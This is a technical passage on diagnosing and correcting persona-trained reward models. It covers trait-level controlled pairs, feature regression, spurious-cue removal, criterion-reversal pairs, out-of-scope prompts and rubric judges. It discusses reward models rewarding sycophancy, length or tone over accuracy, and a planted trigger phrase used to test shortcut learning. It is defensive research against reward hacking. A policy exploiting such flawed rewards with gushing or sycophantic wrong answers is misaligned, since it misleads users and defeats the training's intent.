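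Dong and colleagues also compared ways of sharing data between users. The most accurate method trained one reward model on everybody's pairs and used each pair twice, once with the user's identity attached and once with a generic identity:

loss = −α · log P(chosen beats rejected | user) − (1 − α) · log P(chosen beats rejected | generic user)

This blends a personal standard with a common one. It beat separate reward models for each user by up to 6%, so other people's preferences helped predict a given user's. But it only partly preserved the preferences of the Personal-LLM user who agreed with the majority 33% of the time, and a separate reward model served that user better. A persona that general annotators would usually reject is in a similar position to this user.

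Training on many users also helped with new users when their tastes overlapped. One method learned from many users how to interpret a few examples. On Personal-LLM, it needed only 30 to 300 preference pairs from a new user to approach the accuracy of a reward model trained on that user's full set of about 100,000. On P-SOUPS, where users' preferences directly oppose each other, it failed to learn the preferences of even the users in its training data, and more pairs didn't help.

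Dong and colleagues tested safety and reasoning only on the separate reward models, each trained further on one user's pairs. Their results show how much this narrow second stage can lower scores. They did not test models that also had general pairs mixed into the further training, so the results don't show how much of the drop mixing would prevent.

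## Testing and correcting a reward model with controlled pairs

A drop in RewardBench scores can show that persona training has damaged a reward model's general judgement, but it is little evidence of how the model scores the persona itself. A developer can test this with a small set of controlled pairs, which are answers written to differ in only one way. The developer can also train the model on such pairs to correct the faults found in the test.

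### Plotting score against trait level

Suppose the persona is warm. The developer picks 200 prompts, including some that resemble the persona data, some ordinary requests and some where warmth would be out of place. For each prompt, a language model writes a correct answer and rewrites it at trait levels 0 to 3, keeping the facts and the length the same. Level 1 is as warm as the persona answers in the training set, and levels 2 and 3 are warmer. People who don't know the intended levels then check that the answers differ in warmth and are equally accurate and complete.

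The developer also writes a plain answer and a level-3 answer that contain the same factual error. These show how much accuracy counts against warmth. Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero, so each score should be measured from the plain correct answer to the same prompt. Here are average scores for five invented reward models:

| Pattern | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 0, error | Level 3, error |
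|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse | 0 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 6.6 | −0.2 | 6.4 |
| Steady rise, errors penalised | 0 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 6.6 | −3.0 | 3.6 |
| Healthy peak | 0 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 0.8 | −3.0 | −2.2 |
| Indifference | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | −3.0 | −3.1 |
| Style boundary | 0 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.0 | −0.2 | 2.8 |

A rising curve alone doesn't prove collapse, because the reward model may still respond to other qualities. The collapsed model barely penalises the error. The model with a steady rise penalises it more, but still scores a gushing wrong answer 3.6 points above a plain correct one, so a policy trained against it could fail in much the same way. Perhaps mo's sycophancy model learned a style boundary, with one jump in score between two ways of writing and almost no change on either side.

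A peak in the score is good only if it falls at the level of warmth the developer wants, which may be 0 for a question about an overdose. The developer should therefore plot each type of prompt separately. If the score rises with warmth on half the prompts and falls on the other half, the average may show no effect. It also helps to have two different models write the answers, since a reward model that has learned one model's style may respond to warmth only in that model's text.

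Rewriting an answer leaves its own traces in the text, so Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote each answer twice, once to add a feature and once more to remove it, and compared the two rewrites. Both sides of the pair had then passed through the same rewriter. In their appendix, the prompt for removing list structure is instead an instruction to remove agreeable language, word for word the same as the sycophancy prompt. This may only be a copying mistake in the appendix, but such a mistake could easily spoil a set of pairs, so a developer would do well to read a sample of the rewrites.

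The test needs a fair number of prompts. Even with 100 pairs per feature, Bharadwaj and colleagues report changes in how often a model prefers the exaggerated version with 95% intervals that extend 10 to 15 percentage points either way. Recording how much the two scores differ, as well as which answer won, usually gives more information from the same pairs.

### What held-out accuracy misses

Held-out trait pairs compare only levels 0 and 1, so every reward model in the table except the indifferent one would do well on them, including the collapsed one.

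The same problem arises with any feature that is more common in chosen answers. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, point out that if the chosen answer is longer in 80% of pairs, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy just by counting tokens. They also show that when such a feature is perfectly correlated with real quality, it is impossible to tell from the preference data which of the two produced the labels. Held-out pairs from the same source don't help, because they share the correlation. Persona pairs in which the two sides have different authors have the same problem.

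### Regressing scores on features of the data

A developer can also look for unwanted influences without writing new answers. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025, presented at AAAI) did this with Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the texts in 160,800 pairs for 19 yes-or-no features. Helpfulness and harmlessness were the intended targets. The other 17 were "spoiler" features, such as eloquence and a positive tone, that a reward model might pick up by accident.

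The researchers then fitted a linear regression to the reward model's scores:

r(x, y) = α_x + Σ β_f · f(x, y) + error

Here f(x, y) is 1 if the text has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and α_x absorbs anything that depends only on the prompt. The coefficient β_f, which they call the feature's imprint, is the number of points the feature adds when the other features stay the same. They compared two public reward models with 435 million parameters each. One had trained on three datasets, and the other on the same three plus Anthropic's pairs.

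The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 in the earlier model to 2.09 in the later one, on a scale that ran from about −8.5 to 6.2. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Training on Anthropic's data appears to have moved the reward towards the intended features, though the later model still rewarded eloquence. For a persona, it would be worrying if the trait's imprint grew while those of accuracy and helpfulness shrank.

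The later model agreed with the human choice in 74% of pairs, compared with 57% for the earlier model. In 8% of pairs, the earlier model was right and the later one was wrong. Some of the later model's disagreement with the human choices is probably due to noise in the human labels. GPT-4 Turbo's labels favoured neither answer in 73% of pairs. Among the rest, they matched the human choice in 86% of the pairs that both reward models got right, but in only 34% of those that both got wrong.

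Revel and colleagues also had a small model reword 1% of the pairs while keeping their meaning. Agreement with the human choices fell by three points. When the chosen answer lost its positive tone, the odds that the reward model would switch to the wrong answer rose by about 13%. The effect is modest, but tone alone changed some of the rankings.

One weakness of the method for personas is that a yes-or-no feature gets a single coefficient, which can't show a peak. If levels 1 to 3 all count as "warm" and are equally common, the healthy model in the table gets an imprint of 1.8 and the collapsed one 4.4, but the lower figure doesn't show that the healthy model penalises excess. Labelling each level separately would fix this if the data contain enough answers at the high levels.

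Regression's other weakness is that features can overlap. Revel and colleagues follow a common rule and drop any feature if the others predict more than 80% of its variance. In persona data where a different author wrote each side of a pair, length and formatting might predict warmth that well, and the rule would then drop the feature the developer most wanted to measure. Regression is therefore better suited to scanning for unexpected habits, as OpenAI did with its creature words. A controlled test can then check each suspected habit.

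### Pairs that change only the trait

Bharadwaj and colleagues measured the biases of four reward models and then tried to correct them. They took pairs from the models' own training data in which neither answer showed a given feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer, and kept the original chosen answer as the preferred one. They made 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, added 250 ordinary examples in two cases, and trained the reward models further on this data.

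Skew is how often a reward model prefers the exaggerated version, and miscalibration is how often it disagrees with the majority of three human judges. After the correction, the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, and average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed. The correction worked best for vagueness and jargon, where miscalibration fell by 23 and 17 points. For length it fell by only 3.4 points, which is well within the margin of error.

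Correcting three features at once also worked. After training on 500 pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness, the models preferred the longer version 45.2% of the time, down from 60.1%. People preferred it 33.7% of the time. The models' preference for jargon fell from 47.5% to about 23%, close to the human figure of 20.9%. Their RewardBench scores fell by about 0.9%.

Miscalibration rose by about four points each for structure and sycophancy, although neither change is statistically clear. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the increases to overcorrection. The models' preference for structure already matched people's, and they chose the sycophantic version less often than people did. The added pairs lowered both preferences further because the answer with the feature always lost. In this respect, the pairs are trait-only data with the labels reversed and can teach a reward model that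 less of the feature is always better.

Matching people's skew doesn't guarantee good judgement either. If people and a reward model each choose the sycophantic version half the time, but on unrelated questions, they disagree half the time. Miscalibration on sycophancy was 44.4% after the correction, only a little better than that 50%. The human judgements were also a weak standard, since the reported agreement rate implies that all three judges agreed on only about 22% of the sycophancy pairs that had a clear majority.

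A developer correcting a persona would want to keep some of the trait. That requires versions of the same answer with different amounts of the trait, with the moderate version preferred over both the plain and the excessive ones. In the pairs used here, the chosen answer could also score higher because of its quality, since the rewritten answer was already the worse of the two. Comparing two versions of one answer would measure the trait's effect on the reward more directly.

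### Pairs that separate quality from artefacts

A developer can't write a correction for a habit nobody has noticed. Lu and colleagues divide the more general remedies into those that weaken the influence of unwanted features and those that strengthen that of intended ones.

Liu and colleagues take the former approach, and their method requires no new text. For each prompt, they borrow the answer pairs of two other prompts, which gives six answers and 15 possible pairs. One is the original pair, and eight match an on-topic answer with an off-topic one, with the on-topic answer labeled as preferred. The remaining six contain two off-topic answers and are labeled as ties. Length, formatting and stock phrases then appear about equally often in preferred and rejected answers, so they no longer predict the label by themselves. The method turned 700,000 pairs into 2.4 million training examples,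 after most of the easy added pairs were removed.

Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy on difficult chat comparisons rose the most, from 51.5% to 65.6%, while accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. From 64 answers, the new reward model picked ones averaging 1,770 characters, compared with 2,992 for the standard model. The new model's choices had a length-adjusted win rate of 62.8% against GPT-4, up from 40.5%.

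Liu and colleagues also planted an artefact by adding the words "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen answers. They trained both kinds of reward model, then put the same words in front of some of the answers the models had to choose between. The standard model favoured the marked answers more strongly than the other did. Planting a harmless phrase like this is an easy way to test how readily a reward model learns shortcuts under a given training recipe.

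The method suits a persona poorly because it treats anything that doesn't depend on the prompt as an artefact, including a persona meant to appear in every answer. Four of the six ties pair an answer from the chosen side with one from the rejected side, which in persona data would mean a tie between a warm answer and a plain one. If the reward model had to use a single trait weight everywhere, four such ties for every unanimous persona pair would give a pooled rate of 60% and a weight of 0.41. But a network can learn to recognise off-topic answers and give warmth no credit in them, while still rewarding ever more of it in answers that fit the question.

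*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents Crome, a method that concentrates on the intended features, so nobody has to name the unwanted ones. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy or clarity, and rewrites an answer to make it better or worse on one of them. Crome labels the better version as preferred. To limit the influence of other changes made in the rewrite, it also matches pairs of answers with an unrelated question and labels them as ties.

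They compared Crome with their own version of Liu and colleagues' method, using the same preference data. These are the RewardBench results for Bradley–Terry reward models built on Gemma 2 9B:

| Training | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3% | 58.9% | 69.3% | 91.2% | 79.1% |
| Liu and colleagues' method | 97.2% | 69.2% | 73.1% | 94.4% | 83.5% |
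| Crome | 96.3% | 65.8% | 84.1% | 95.7% | 85.5% |

Most of Crome's advantage over the older method comes from its safety scores. In six comparisons across different base models and types of reward model, Crome scored lower than the older method on ordinary chat five times and on hard chat three times. A persona matters most in conversation, so Crome's higher average is no reason to expect it to judge tone better. The ties do seem important, since every version that included some form of them did better than one trained without any.

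Crome's rewrites would be useful for a persona because they can add factual errors to a warm answer without changing its warmth. Training on such pairs should raise the penalty for errors, which a collapsed reward model lacks. It wouldn't make the reward peak at a moderate level of warmth unless the list of qualities included restraint.

### Pairs whose label reverses with the criterion

A developer can also make a preference depend on an instruction instead of removing it. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (NeurIPS 2024), Pitis, Xiao and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write two answers to each prompt and two criteria that favour opposite answers. For example, one prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One essay is preferred under a criterion about nutrition and history, and the other under a criterion about the food industry.

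Each answer wins once, so a reward model that ignores the criterion minimizes its loss on the two comparisons by scoring both answers equally. Its accuracy can't exceed 50%. Most personas have a natural opposite, so a developer could pair "be warm" with "be matter-of-fact" in the same way.

A standard 7-billion-parameter reward model scored 51.0% on the test pairs when it wasn't given the criterion and 86.7% when it was. After further training on a mixture of reversal pairs and general data, about 34,000 examples in total, it reached 98.5%. On the system-message data from Lee and colleagues, which it had not trained on, accuracy rose from 67.9% to 78.7%. Its accuracy on RewardBench, which tests general judgement, rose from 81.8% to 83.8% without added context.

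Pitis and colleagues then tested criteria that conflict with people's usual preferences. When the criterion asked for bad answers to score higher, the trained model still gave the human favourite the higher score in 51.8% of comparisons from Chatbot Arena. A model that followed the criterion would do so in far fewer than half. The trained model did better on a synthetic dataset, where the figure was 29.3%. A reward model can therefore follow ordinary criteria almost perfectly and still revert to its usual scoring when the criterion is unusual.

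Reversal pairs may also teach the reward model the shortcut that Lee and colleagues found, which is to favour answers that repeat the instruction's wording. And if the criterion is just "be warm", more warmth can still earn more reward. Graded criteria might help, with level 1 preferred to level 3 under "be slightly warm" and the reverse under "be extremely warm". The instruction would then determine which level of warmth earns the most reward, although Pitis and colleagues didn't test this.

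### Prompts outside the trait's scope

A persona can also have the right strength but appear in the wrong contexts. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem for policies, starting from a single sentence of feedback. In one example, the user wants code without explanation in reply to specific Python questions. GPT-4 writes some prompts to which the feedback applies and others that look similar but to which it doesn't, such as whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing. A third set, of unrelated prompts, comes from an existing dataset.

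For prompts in scope, the policy revises its own answer to follow the feedback, and the revision becomes the chosen answer. For all other prompts, the policy trains to reproduce its original answers:

loss = DPO loss (in scope) + λ₁ · imitation loss (unrelated) + λ₂ · imitation loss (similar but out of scope)

Stephan and colleagues report that this method made the model follow the feedback about as well as putting the feedback in the prompt did, while reducing the feedback's spread to other situations by 30%.

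The method does not limit the trait within its scope. Stephan and colleagues derive the best policy for pairs of this kind, where π₊ is the model that writes the revised answers and π₋ is the original model:

π*(y|x) ∝ ( π₊(y|x) / π₋(y|x)^(1−β) )^(1/β)

At β = 1, the policy writes exactly like the model that made the revisions. At lower values, it also avoids answers the original model would have given, so its answers differ from the original model's more than the revisions do. In the earlier toy model, where trait strength has variance 1 in both sources, the average trait level is 1/β, or 1 at β = 1 and 10 at β = 0.1.

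A reward model has no original answers to imitate, but a developer could adapt the idea. For out-of-scope prompts, the developer could label the warm and plain versions of an answer as a tie, or prefer the plain one. The most informative of these prompts closely resemble the persona data, because a reward model can easily learn to stop rewarding the persona in recipes and still reward jokes in every conversation about illness.

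### Cost and coverage compared with general data

| Data | What the developer must supply | What it can determine | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| General preference pairs | Many comparisons, usually labelled by people | The value of common differences in quality | Scores for rare, extreme answers |
| Rewrites that change the trait | Rewrites and a judgement of which level is best | The reward at each level included | Features nobody thought to vary |
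| Answers borrowed from other prompts | Extra computation only | Whether the score depends on the prompt | How much of the trait is too much |
| Rewrites that change one quality | A list of qualities and a capable rewriter | The value of each listed quality | Qualities missing from the list |
| Pairs that reverse with the criterion | Two criteria for every pair of answers | Whether the score follows an instruction | Strength, unless the criteria are graded |
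| Out-of-scope prompts | Prompts where the trait doesn't belong | Where the trait earns reward | Strength where it does belong |

Controlled pairs fill the specific gap that trait-only data leave with far less work than general pairs. In the toy model, 30,000 general pairs contained only about 80 answers at level 3, and a language model can write that many on request. Deciding which version should win is harder, because the preferred amount of warmth is a matter of taste and the judges of sycophantic answers were seldom unanimous.

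The corrections described above all relied on general preference data as well. Bharadwaj and colleagues started from finished general reward models. Liu and colleagues added their pairs to general datasets, as did Srivastava and colleagues. Pitis and colleagues started from a general reward model and kept general pairs in the mixture. The results therefore don't show whether controlled pairs could repair a reward model trained only on a persona. Such a model would also have to learn what makes an answer useful, and it is unlikely to learn that from a few hundred rewrites.

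### Judges that follow a written rubric

Another option is to replace the learned reward model with a language model that scores each answer against a written rubric. This judge isn't trained on persona pairs, which can teach a reward model that more warmth is always better, and the rubric can state where warmth becomes excessive. It is uncertain how closely the judge follows the rubric when the rubric conflicts with the judge's existing biases.

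Prompted judges do well with an ordinary criterion. In Pitis and colleagues' test, Llama 3 70B Instruct chose correctly in 92.5% of the reversal pairs and GPT-4 Turbo in 90.1%. But when the instructions asked for bad answers to score higher, GPT-4 Turbo still chose the human favourite in 39.3% of the Chatbot Arena comparisons. Both models are more than two years old, and newer ones probably follow such instructions better. Bharadwaj and colleagues found a strong preference for sycophantic answers in judges asked only which response was better. A rubric would have to overcome this default preference.

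*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent results on judging without a rubric. Each of its 2,830 pairs has one answer that meets a particular user's stated needs and one designed to neglect them. Human evaluators rated the two kinds of answer about 4.9 and 1.5 out of 5 on average for personal fit. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, picked the fitting answer 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject, and GPT-5.1 did so 65% to 71% of the time.

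The judges in that test saw neither the user's profile nor the rubric, so their errors aren't evidence against rubrics. Their correct choices may partly reflect general quality, because the neglectful answers also scored lower for helpfulness, at 4.3 to 4.6 compared with 4.9 to 5.0. Ma and colleagues suggest that personal needs partly overlap with what most people want. The results suggest that a strong judge can't reliably infer an unstated preference, so a developer who wants a moderate persona should write down the limit.

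The trait-level test also works for a prompted judge. The developer can run it once with a rubric that asks for a single warm remark and once with one that asks for warmth throughout. If the same level of warmth scores highest both times, the judge isn't using that part of the rubric.
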